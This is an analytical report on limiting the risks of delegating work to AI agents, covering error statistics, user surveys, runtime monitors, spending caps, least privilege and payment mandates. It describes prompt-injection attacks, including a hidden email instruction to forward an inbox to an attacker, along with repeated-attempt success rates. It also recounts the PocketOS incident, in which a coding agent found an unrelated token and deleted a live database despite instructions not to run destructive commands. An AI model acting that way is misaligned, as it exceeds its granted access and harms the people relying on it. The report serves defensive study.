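Even if a developer can't make an agent fail less often, the agent can hand over the tasks it is likely to get wrong. Conformal prediction uses past results to provide a guarantee for the next case.

Suppose an agent reads the amount due from scanned invoices, and a firm has checked 99 of its readings by hand. The firm ranks the errors by size and finds that the 95th smallest is $12. If these invoices and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival was equally likely, the next invoice's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being $12 or less. This holds regardless of how the agent works, but it does not limit the size of the error in the remaining cases, which could be $13 or $40,000.

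Conformal risk control extends this reasoning to other kinds of error. Suppose the agent reports its confidence in each reading, pays the invoice if the confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise passes it to a clerk. The firm wants the agent to pay a wrong amount on at most 5% of all invoices. For each threshold, it counts the wrong payments, adds one in case the agent also pays the next invoice wrongly, and divides by 100.

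| Confidence threshold | Invoices the agent pays | Mistakes | (Mistakes + 1) / 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 9 | 10% |
| 70% | 85 | 6 | 7% |
| 80% | 70 | 4 | 5% |
| 90% | 45 | 1 | 2% |

The firm picks 80%, the lowest threshold that meets its target. The guarantee covers all invoices, including those that go to the clerk. Of the 70 invoices that the agent paid without the clerk, 4 (5.7%) were wrong.

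The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 99 invoices the firm might have checked. With an unlucky set, the firm could choose a threshold that lets through more mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* describes a stricter approach, which accepts the agent's output only if an upper confidence bound on the error rate is below the limit. Four mistakes in 99 invoices give a 95% upper bound of about 9%, so the firm would have to move to the 90% threshold, where the bound is 4.7%. The clerk would then handle more than half the invoices.

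If the firm wants to limit the average loss in dollars, it must know the largest loss that one task can cause. It adds that amount to its past losses, instead of adding one extra mistake. If a task can lose at most the $50,000 in the account and the target is $5 per task, the firm needs at least 9,999 checked tasks, even if none of them lost money. With $500 in the account, 99 loss-free tasks are enough. If there is no cap on the loss, no amount of data can establish a limit on the average.

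Abstaining also works only if the agent tends to be less confident when it fails. Rabanser and colleagues found that on the airline tasks, most models' confidence was no better than chance at picking out failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models showed some ability to pick them out. If confidence were random in the invoice example, the firm would have to send more than half the invoices to the clerk to reduce the mistakes from nine to four.

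Exchangeability is also a strong assumption. It fails if a large supplier redesigns its invoices or the developer updates the model. Pan and colleagues note that it also fails when data arrive as a stream and each case depends on the last, for example when an agent misreads a supplier's details once and reuses them all week.

### Attackers who keep trying

Someone who designs invoices to fool the agent violates exchangeability, and can keep trying after a failed attempt. Some developers now publish success rates for such attacks in system cards, which report a model's test results. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on and no extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached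 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

If attempts were independent, eight would have been enough to reach 79%. The much slower rise suggests that some test situations were far harder to attack than others. It also means that the single-attempt rate alone is not enough to calculate the risk from repeated attempts. For an agent that reads hundreds of messages from strangers, the 200-attempt figure is more relevant.

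In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attacks even though it had no safeguards. If the attacks are treated as independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%, and that limit applies only to attacks like those tested. The model's results were different in the graphical interface, so knowing only which model is used is a poor basis for judging risk.

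Opus 4.6 is no longer Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. But on coding and computer-use safety tests, Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

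## How people and firms limit what they delegate

Once a user has estimated an agent's failure rate, a simple rule is to delegate when the benefit exceeds the sum of the expected loss, the cost of checking the work and an allowance for risk. The allowance is needed because most people would rather lose $5 for certain than take a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $50,000, even though the expected loss is the same.

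Suppose an agent saves its user $20 worth of time on a task whether or not it succeeds, but loses the $50,000 in the user's account if it fails. A risk-neutral user, who cares only about the average result, accepts any probability of failure below 1 in 2,500 ($20 / $50,000).

Economists often model a more cautious person with logarithmic utility, under which losing half of one's wealth is equally bad for rich and poor. A user with $60,000 in total has $60,020 after a success and $10,020 after a failure, so delegating is worthwhile if

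(1 − p) × ln(60,020) + p × ln(10,020) > ln(60,000)

This holds for failure rates below about 1 in 5,400. At that rate the expected loss is $9.31, and the remaining $10.69 of the benefit is the allowance for risk. The table shows the highest failure rate that different users would accept.

| User | $50,000 exposed | $500 exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 25 |
| Logarithmic utility, $1 million of wealth | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 25 |
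| Logarithmic utility, $60,000 of wealth | 1 in 5,400 | 1 in 25 |
| Logarithmic utility, $50,000 of wealth | 1 in 19,600 | 1 in 25 |

Someone whose entire wealth is in the account needs an agent almost eight times as reliable as a risk-neutral user does. With only $500 exposed, the difference between the users nearly disappears, because none of them would be badly hurt by losing it. The lower standard is also easier to test, because showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 25 takes only 74 trials without a failure, compared with about 7,500 for a rate below 1 in 2,500.

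### Assistance or full automation

The user could also keep the final decision, for example by approving or rejecting each payment the agent prepares. Suppose each check costs $5 of the user's time and catches 90% of the agent's failures. The benefit falls from $20 to $15 per task, but only a tenth of the failures still cause a loss. For a risk-neutral user, the best choice depends on the failure rate.

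| Exposure | Full automation is best | Assistance is best | Doing the task oneself is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Below 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 333 | Above 1 in 333 |
| $500 | Below 1 in 90 | 1 in 90 to 3 in 10 | Above 3 in 10 |

An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks needs a human check if a failure can cost $50,000, but not if it can cost only $500. Someone who caps the loss at $500 can therefore reasonably let the same agent work alone.

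### Agents with different values

Besides failing by accident, an agent might make choices its user wouldn't make because it has different beliefs or goals. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) examines when delegating to such an agent is still rational. According to the paper, this depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the user's, and which decisions and options are open to it (its reach).

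Herrmann and colleagues' main result is that delegating every decision is much harder to justify than delegating some. It is rational only if, for every decision, the user expects to do at least as well by letting the agent choose as by choosing herself. If the two share the same values, an earlier theorem shows that this requires "total trust", which means that whenever the user learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, she must expect that too. Herrmann and colleagues extend this to agents whose values may differ from the user's. Once the user knows what the agent believes and wants, any option she prefers to another must also be the one the agent prefers, which in practice requires near-perfect alignment.

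One kind of decision requires much less agreement between user and agent. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains, and the user, who thinks rain is 50% likely, doesn't yet know the ticket's price. The agent will estimate the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. She is convinced that both estimates are far too close to 50%, and that rain is certain if the agent estimates 60% and impossible if it estimates 40%. She should let the agent decide whether to buy, because she expects it to buy only when rain is coming if the price is between 40 and 60 cents, and at other prices it does what she would have done without it. They can still disagree about a purchase. If the agent estimates 60% and the ticket costs 90 cents, it will refuse a ticket that she would want once she knew the estimate.

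Better information doesn't always make up for different values. In one of the paper's examples, a box contains −$5, $3 or $8 with equal probability, and Alice gains $2 on average by always opening it. Bob can rule out one of the wrong amounts, but he values every outcome either $4 more or $3 less than she does, with equal probability. If he decides for her, her average gain falls to $1.92. (The paper's score for Bob leaves out two of his correct choices, but Alice should keep the decision either way.)

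Another example doesn't work as published. The box now contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, so Alice would leave it shut. Bob, who dislikes risk, can again rule out one amount. The paper concludes that Alice should still delegate to him for a $50 fee. But even the best use of his information would earn her only $29.17 on average, which is less than the fee. The conclusion would hold if he charged $10.

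The paper's last example changes only the agent's reach. Alice can open three boxes and earns 67 cents per box on average. Bob has the same beliefs and values but can also open two boxes that always pay, which raises the average to $1.90. According to the paper, more reach can also make things worse. An agent with a bank login can save its user time by making payments, but fraudsters can also send it requests that would never have reached the user.

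The proofs assume that both parties have consistent beliefs and always maximise expected utility, and that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values. The method for scoring limited delegation covers only single yes-or-no decisions. Herrmann and colleagues accept that AI systems rarely meet these conditions, but argue that if universal delegation is hard to justify for an idealised agent, it must be harder to justify for an opaque one. That argument seems right, but the case for limited delegation is harder to apply, because the user has to know roughly what decisions the agent will face, and prompt injection allows an attacker to choose some of them.

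### What agents do in practice

Hua and colleagues predict that rational users will keep agents to low-stakes tasks when they can't cap the loss in advance. Usage logs seem to support this. Anthropic used its model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, and only 0.8% were irreversible.

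Even if only 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, a job with 200 calls includes 1.6 irreversible ones on average. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where people can often undo an edit, so the rate may be low because of where agents are most useful and not because their users are careful. The risk ratings are also rough. Agents trading cryptocurrency on their own received an average risk score of only 2.2 out of 10, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

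Humans were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. If complex tasks can do more damage, this is the opposite of what should happen under the decision rule. Anthropic's explanation is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Firms that build agents for regular use impose clearer limits. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the developers of 86 agents in use or on trial. Among the developers who answered the question, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a human intervened. Sixteen of the 20 teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment always looks up the coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order. Only one team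 let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox, a test environment separate from the live system. Another gave its agent read-only access, so it could report a bug but not change anything.

These firms used agents in high-stakes fields, but they limited what the agents could do and kept people in charge of the final step. 44% of the agents were used in finance and banking, and 69% retrieved confidential data. Hua and colleagues' prediction therefore fits much better if "low-stakes" describes the agent's authority rather than its industry.

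The evidence is limited because the researchers found many of the participants through their professional networks. They present the results as qualitative evidence, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They also collected their data between April and November 2025, when the teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and developers may well give today's much stronger models more freedom. A survey from about the same time by Harvard Business Review and the software company Workato similarly found that agents weren't in charge of core business functions (Kulp, 2025, *Business leaders still don't trust AI agents, Harvard survey shows*).

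Individuals say they want similar limits. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), 289 American adults considered 45 scenarios from everyday life and work. In their written answers, they tended to accept an agent doing much of a task as long as a human kept oversight, approval or the final decision. People who trusted the AI more or expected to save money wanted more automation, while those worried about losing personal fulfilment wanted less. This last concern doesn't depend on reliability, since someone who enjoys planning holidays may not want even a reliable agent to do it.

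In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students used an agent for five tasks that differed in privacy, stakes and reversibility, including finding information in files and emailing a professor. They often put up with imperfect work, but not with unauthorised actions that they couldn't undo or that other people could see. This matches the decision rule quite well, since a bad email to a professor could do much more harm than a bad draft, which wastes only a few minutes.

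### Where the 60% figure comes from

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that some 60% of business leaders admit to intentionally slowing implementation because of possible errors and malfunctions. This seems to be direct evidence that fear of errors holds firms back. They use the statistic to argue that firms need insurance for AI agents, at a time when insurers have started excluding AI risks from their policies. Several of them work for insurers or for a company that underwrites AI.

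Their source is *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (Apotheker, 2026), a World Economic Forum article by the chief marketing officer of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which ran the survey. It covered 2,360 executives in 16 markets, including 640 CEOs, mostly at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The 60% figure refers only to CEOs, so "business leaders" is too broad. If all 640 answered the question, 60% is about 384 people.

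The wording of the survey question is hard to find. BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), a presentation of the survey results, doesn't include it. The presentation does contain a 60% figure, but that is the share of their AI budgets that the most enthusiastic CEOs spend on agents. Without the wording, it is unclear how long the CEOs delayed or whether they were talking about agents or AI in general. Slowing a project is also different from limiting it to low-stakes work. A bank that spends an extra six months testing a payment agent may still give it full access.

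The presentation shows that errors are one worry among several. 53% of the executives named privacy and cybersecurity among their top three concerns about AI, 41% a lack of control or understanding, 39% regulation, and 38% technological failure. Only 6% of organisations planned to cut their investment if it didn't pay off in 2026.

CEOs are also under pressure to move faster. Half of the CEOs in BCG's survey thought their job depended on getting AI right. In a separate survey in March, reported in BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026), 61% of CEOs agreed that their board was rushing AI transformation. A CEO might therefore slow deployment because of errors and still deploy faster than they would by following the decision rule.

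### Users who approve almost everything

Many individuals give agents far more access than these surveys suggest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission before each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can run or delete almost anything on a computer. Such access can be disastrous, as when a coding agent deleted the database of the company PocketOS in April 2026.

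Most commands are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

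The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files were at risk. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review these requests badly. But the result is too extreme to dismiss. In the earlier $50,000 example, a check that catches 90% of failures is worth up to $18, but one that catches 13.6% is worth only up to $2.72.

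People pay attention to some decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented. A plan is easier to judge than a shell command, and a user who rejects one can expect a better one. But users usually reject a plan to get better work, not because they have judged how much damage the agent might do.

Users also require manual approval less often as they gain experience. Anthropic's earlier study found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had reached 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Many seem to have switched from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. This works for a slow mistake in a long coding job, but not when the agent deletes a database in a few seconds.

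Anthropic concludes that current models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It bases this partly on METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. By contrast, only about 0.1% of Claude Code turns lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic notes that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's measures how long a task takes a person, and a model may finish it much faster. A 50% success rate is also a poor reason to leave an agent alone with anything valuable, since the user in the $500 example wouldn't accept a failure rate above 4%.

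### Is the size of the loss the reason?

The limits that firms set could reflect worry about large losses or weak performance by the agents, since both would produce much the same pattern. If an agent usually goes wrong after ten steps, a firm will stop it there even when failure does no harm, because the work is no use. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues found that the reasons for step limits included problem complexity, unpredictable planning and speed.

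The difficulty of checking an agent's work also limits delegation. Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no formal benchmark for their agent, and some learned about mistakes only much later. Errors by an AI agent that handles insurance, for instance, may first show up as financial losses or delays for patients. A firm that can't estimate how often its agent fails has good reason to keep a human involved, even when the possible loss is small.

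Regulation also limits delegation, but probably less than concerns about reliability do. Security and compliance requirements for older systems restricted deployment in five of the 20 cases. In the survey, 17% of developers named compliance as their top priority, compared with 38% for technical performance, which includes reliability.

Habit and default settings explain part of the individual behaviour. New Claude Code users approved each action partly because the software prompted them to, and some of the later change came from people adjusting their settings. Anthropic reports that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which is enough time for approving actions to become a habit. The increase with experience may also overstate how much individuals changed, because people who trusted the agent from the start were more likely to stay for 750 sessions.

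The surveys can't separate these causes. People who trust AI want to delegate more, but using an agent successfully also builds trust, so either could cause the other. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) describes earlier research in which willingness to delegate correlated more strongly with trust than with risk. The student study comes closer to testing the causes separately because its tasks differed in stakes and reversibility. But emailing a professor differs from searching through files in many other ways, including how embarrassing a mistake would be.

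The interviews give the best evidence that the size of the loss affects what firms delegate. Developers told Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues that they released agents inside their own companies first because mistakes there had smaller consequences and people were available to supervise. This is a direct statement of their reasons, though people can be wrong about their own motives. Anthropic's test with the dangerous command is the only one of these studies that shows cause and effect by changing what people saw. A clearly dangerous request was usually not enough to make them stop, but the test did not examine whether they would have been more careful with more to lose.

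An experiment could answer that question by giving randomly chosen users the same agent with either $500 or $50,000 at risk, and comparing which tasks they delegate and how often they check. Varying who bears the loss from a failure would also help. Approving everything could be rational for an employee, who saves time by skipping the permission requests, while their employer may bear the loss if the agent deletes the company's files.

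## Limiting what the agent is able to do

A firm can use a runtime monitor instead of having staff approve every request. The monitor is ordinary code that runs outside the model and allows or refuses each tool call by fixed rules.

Suppose an agent pays a firm's invoices. The model's request to pay a supplier $400 goes to the monitor, which holds the bank login so that the agent doesn't need it. The monitor checks the tool name, payee and amount against its rules. If the rules allow the payment, the monitor sends it to the bank. Otherwise it returns an error message, and the model can try something else.

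*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor of this kind. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The tasks are to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. One of those emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker, and the model tries to follow it. The monitor blocks any call that no rule allows. At that point, the rules allow messages to the user's own Slack account, but no rule allows sending email, so the forwarding fails and the agent goes on to post the summary.

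Since the 1970s, security engineers have set three requirements for a monitor that allows or blocks actions: every action must pass through it, nothing it controls can alter it, and it must be small enough to verify. These conditions are hard to meet in full. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, built a monitor whose core they proved correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The guarantee still depends on unproved Python code that translates the rules and passes on the calls, and on each tool doing only what its description lists. When the researchers registered a tool with an incomplete description, the monitor allowed a deletion that the description didn't list.

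### A spending cap that holds for any model

Let B be the budget and S the total of all payments approved so far. When the agent asks to pay an amount a, the monitor approves the payment only if S + a ≤ B, and then immediately adds a to S. An approval therefore leaves S at B or less, and a refusal leaves S unchanged. Since S starts at zero, it can never exceed B, however many requests the agent makes. If all spending passes through the monitor, the agent's direct spending can't exceed B either.

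The proof assumes nothing about the model. It holds whether the model is confused, under an attacker's control or deliberately trying to overspend.

The spending limit depends on careful bookkeeping. The monitor must reject negative amounts, because a payment of −$400 would add $400 to the remaining budget. It must also count fees, as the payment company Dakota does when it counts a payment of 100 with a fee of 10 as 110. Shivakumar and colleagues' monitor charges the budget before the tool runs and does not refund it if the tool fails, since a payment that seems to have failed may have gone through. This preserves the limit, but failed payments use up the budget.

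A cap that resets doesn't limit total spending over time, just as an account's balance doesn't if its owner keeps topping it up. *APEX* (2026) uses a daily budget, and an agent allowed $100 a day can spend $200 in the few minutes around midnight. Dakota also warns customers not to confuse one shared cap with separate caps for each payee. A $500 cap on each of three payees allows $1,500 in total.

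### How the cap fails

If the agent pays another way, such as with a card number from an old email, the monitor's total no longer matches what the agent has spent. The proof is still correct, but it covers only the payments the monitor records.

The cap can also fail when two requests arrive together. Suppose $100 of the budget is left and the agent asks for two payments of $80. If the monitor checks both against the $100 before recording either, it approves both.

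*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) reproduced this fault with three sub-agents that shared a budget of 60 millionths of a dollar for calls to an AI model. In all 30 runs, the three checked the balance before any had spent anything, and each then spent 23 millionths, for a total of 69. Khan then added a lock, which lets only one sub-agent at a time check the balance and reserve money, and none of the 30 runs went over budget. But only one of the three sub-agents got to work in each run. The program couldn't know the exact cost of a call in advance, so it reserved 31 millionths for each, and two reservations would have exceeded the budget.

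Khan built this example to fail, but he also collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending on AI models. The worst case cost one user about $2,150. He found these cases by searching public bug reports for them, so they show that overspending recurs across many projects, but they don't measure how common it is.

Finally, the cap limits only spending. An agent can delete a database or send a passport to a fraudster without paying anyone. The cap also would not have stopped the agent in the Davos case from promising 24,000 Swiss francs.

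### Least privilege

A firm can limit other kinds of harm by withholding permissions. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces the principle of least privilege, that a component should have exactly the rights its job needs, to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. An agent that pays invoices needs to read them and pay approved suppliers, but it doesn't need to add a supplier or change an account number.

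People often give agents more permissions than they need because it is easier. According to the Amazon Web Services guide *Predictable task execution*, developers commonly write permissions with wildcards, which match everything of a certain type, or in whatever way made the first launch convenient. An unexpected decision by the model can then affect systems that have nothing to do with the agent's job.

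Permissions should also expire. If a login token (a string of characters that works like a password) lasts ten minutes, an agent that finds it a month later can't use it. But expiry doesn't limit what the agent does while the token works, and software can do a lot in ten minutes.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a login problem and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway, the company that hosted the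 database, a single command that deleted the live database in nine seconds.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect their cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old copy. Railway later recovered the data.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know it could also delete volumes. He says every Railway token had full power because customers couldn't restrict them. Railway disputes this. Its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could limit a token to one workspace, one project or even one environment, and that this token had the broadest scope, covering the whole account. He concedes that Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious.

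Both may be partly right. The limits Abdelwahab describes for ordinary tokens restrict where a token works but not what it can do there. A token that worked only in the staging environment would have stopped the agent from deleting the live database, but it probably couldn't have managed the live site's domains. For that job, PocketOS needed a token that could change domains and do nothing else. Railway offered more detailed permissions, but it had designed them for outside apps acting on a user's behalf.

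The loss was possible because a token meant for domains also had permission to delete volumes. A spending cap would not have helped, since deleting a volume costs nothing. A monitor on the agent's Railway tools would not have helped either if the agent could still run shell commands, because it sent the deletion with one. The agent also ignored written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing."

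Railway's documentation stated that deleting a volume through the programming interface was immediate and permanent. A Railway employee repeated this in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread in the company's support forum, after a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April asked for help. The employee added that customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to change their minds. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), published a week after the PocketOS deletion, announced the same 48-hour delay for the programming interface. The delay doesn't stop an agent from deleting a volume, but it gives the owner time to undo the deletion.

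### Sandboxes

PocketOS could also have run the agent in a sandbox with access only to chosen files and network addresses. Blocking access to the file that held the token would have prevented the agent from using the token, and blocking connections to Railway would have prevented it from deleting anything there.

A sandbox lets the agent write and run any program, which is useful for coding, but it gives only rough control. If it allows connections to the firm's bank, for example, it can't allow a $400 payment while blocking a $40,000 one. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) contrasts sandboxes with a fixed set of tools, which is easier to police but stops the agent from combining actions freely. The paper proposes making agents write their programs in a language whose type checker rejects programs that break the rules before they run.

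A sandbox also protects nothing if someone sets it up incorrectly. In several cases in 2026, a misconfigured test environment left models connected to real systems.

### Languages for writing the rules

The simplest rule is a list of permitted tools, but it is often too crude. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, an agent reads a landlord's notice and raises the monthly rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. The notice also contains an attacker's hidden instruction to redirect another regular payment to his account. The agent would use the same tool for both changes, so a monitor that checks only the tool's name must allow both or neither. Progent's rules can also check the arguments, such as which payment the agent is changing and by how much.

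Some rules depend on what happened earlier. *Sapien* (2026) describes permitted sequences of calls, so a rule could require the agent to read an invoice and then pay exactly the amount on it. The monitor allows a call only if the calls so far, plus the new one, form the start of a permitted sequence. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) covers systems of several agents, where one agent's actions can determine what another may do. *Sapien* also accepts rules in plain English, which a language model interprets. These are easier to write, but a monitor that relies on them can make the same kinds of unpredictable mistakes as the agent.

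Changing an agent's permissions safely is hard, because even widening one can block legitimate work. Shivakumar and colleagues imagine an agent with two permits, the first to delete file B once and the second to delete file A once. The monitor that enforces them uses the first permit that fits. Someone then widens the first permit to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it now uses up that permit, and the remaining one lets it delete A again but not B. The researchers wrote a checker for such changes and tested it on 51 of them. It approved all 21 that kept every legitimate sequence of actions working and none of the 30 that broke one. A change can pass this check and still be unsafe. For example, doubling the number of emails an agent may send breaks no legitimate sequence, but it lets the agent send a second copy of a report that should go out once.

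### Measured security and lost work

Writing rules for every task by hand would take too long, so Progent has a language model write them from the user's request and revise them as the agent learns more. A separate program uses logic to check whether the new rules allow anything that the old ones didn't. Revisions that only remove permissions take effect automatically, but someone must approve any that add permissions, so an attacker who fools the model can't quietly give the agent more power. Only 6% of the revisions needed approval.

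Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of everyday agent tasks with planted attacks. The attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On another benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They had the system approve every new permission automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a security-conscious person reviewed the rules instead, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. The main tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

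A low attack success rate can make a monitor look better than it is, because an attack that the agent ignores counts as blocked even if the monitor would have let it through. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested five defences without the agent. They generated thousands of calls that the 97 legitimate tasks in AgentDojo didn't need, and checked whether each defence would allow them. They weighted each call by the harm it could do, from 1 for reading an irrelevant file to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or other people. The table shows the results when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the rules or judged the calls, along with two sets of rules for comparison.

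| Defence | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Planted attacks allowed | Tasks completed without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 35.5% | 99 of 609 | Not tested |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | 74 of 581 | 92.4%, 89.0% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 46 of 609 | 85.6%, 50.5% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 34 of 609 | 87.6%, 87.6% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 16 of 609 | 86.6%, 64.9% |
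| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 25 of 609 | 85.6%, 74.2% |
| Exact rules from the answer key | 0.2% | 1 of 609 | Not tested |

AC4A, Progent, CaMeL and Permission Assistant allowed similar amounts of unneeded access, and the margins of error overlap too much to rank them. They differed far more in how many tasks they stopped the agent from completing. Progent did not reduce the share of tasks completed, while AC4A lowered it by 35 percentage points, or 46 when a smaller model wrote the rules. In the rent example, Progent allowed the correct payment of 1,200 but would also have allowed a payment of 0.01. CaMeL, which tracks where data came from, refused even the correct payment. Permission Assistant allowed only the correct payment.

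The exact rules show that much tighter control is possible, but the researchers wrote them from the benchmark's own solutions, which nobody has for a new task. Even these rules blocked at least one necessary call in 21 of the 92 tasks that the researchers could check.

These results also show that a monitor's guarantee is limited. Fixed code enforces the rules reliably, but in each of the five defences a language model either writes the rules or judges the calls. A firm whose agent does the same job every day can avoid relying on a model for this by having a person write the rules once.

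The checks take very little time. With Shivakumar and colleagues' monitor, jobs of three to five calls took 1.3 to 3 milliseconds in total, plus about 22 milliseconds of setup per job. This is negligible next to the time a model takes to write a request.

Their monitor also stopped the harmful action in all of their fixed attacks, but it didn't help the agent complete its real task. With the open model Qwen, 15 of 20 attacks made an unprotected agent send out a private report, and none did with the monitor. With or without the monitor, the agent completed its real task only 5 times out of 20 because the attack had distracted it. In a separate trial with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, none of the 18 attacks on each setup succeeded even without a monitor, so the trial showed no benefit from the monitor. However, 18 failed attacks still leave a success rate of up to 15% possible.

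### Payment mandates

An online shop needs to know whether the customer authorised an agent's purchase, and a firm's own monitor is of little use to the shop for this. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent address this with mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay.

*Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, AP2's current specification, requires a Checkout Mandate for the shop and a Payment Mandate for the company that supplies the card details. If the user is present, they see the final basket and sign both. Otherwise, they sign "open" versions in advance, which set conditions such as a maximum price and name the agent's digital key. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it fills in the details and signs with that key. The user always signs on a screen that no language model controls.

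The shop checks that the basket in the mandate matches the one it offered and meets every condition. The card company checks the payment conditions before it releases the card details. Both must use ordinary deterministic code for these checks, even if a language model handles the rest of their business.

The weak point is that an agent can reuse a mandate. Suppose a user signs an open mandate for one pair of shoes costing up to $100, and the agent presents it to two shops. Each shop sees a valid mandate. AP2 forbids this, but the rule depends on the agent obeying it, and the specification describes the agent as "a potential attacker". The limit is secure only if someone else, such as the card company, also tracks which mandates the agent has used.

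Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, still a draft, similarly links signatures from the card provider, the user and the agent, so that anyone can later check whether the agent stayed within its limits. The user can restrict the shops, items, payees, amounts, total budget and repeat payments. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins. The alliance is now working on both systems, and its chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, warns that without coordination, different systems will represent consent in incompatible ways.

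An agent can satisfy a mandate and still make a bad purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Code can easily check the number of tickets and the price, but it can check the seats only if someone has translated "close to the main stage" into a list of sections. The agent could also pay $950 when similar seats cost $600, or buy tickets after the band has cancelled. A draft submitted in May 2026 to the IETF, which develops internet standards, points out more generally that Verifiable Intent's conditions do not tie a purchase to the state of the world at the time it is made.

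The agent also drafts the conditions that the user signs, so a misunderstanding can end up in the mandate. AP2 requires the agent to repeat back its interpretation of the user's request, and a shop that is unsure can make the user return and confirm. But if the user misses the mistake, the signature is evidence that they agreed to it. Getting the money back then depends on a refund policy or insurance.

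### Harms that nobody specified

The main objection to all these limits is that rules stop only the harms someone has specified. Shivakumar and colleagues accept that their monitor "cannot enforce the missing rule", and they missed one themselves. Their original rules for sending a report required the content to be public but did not require it to come from the report. When they replayed calls that agents had made during the tests, the monitor allowed five that sent unrelated public text to the recipient. They had to add another rule to block those calls.

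Listing what the agent may do, instead of what it may not, helps considerably. Creating a token that could only change domains would not have required PocketOS to imagine an agent deleting its database. But the objection still applies to the permitted actions, since no list of tools will prevent an agent that is allowed to email customers from sending them something false or offensive.

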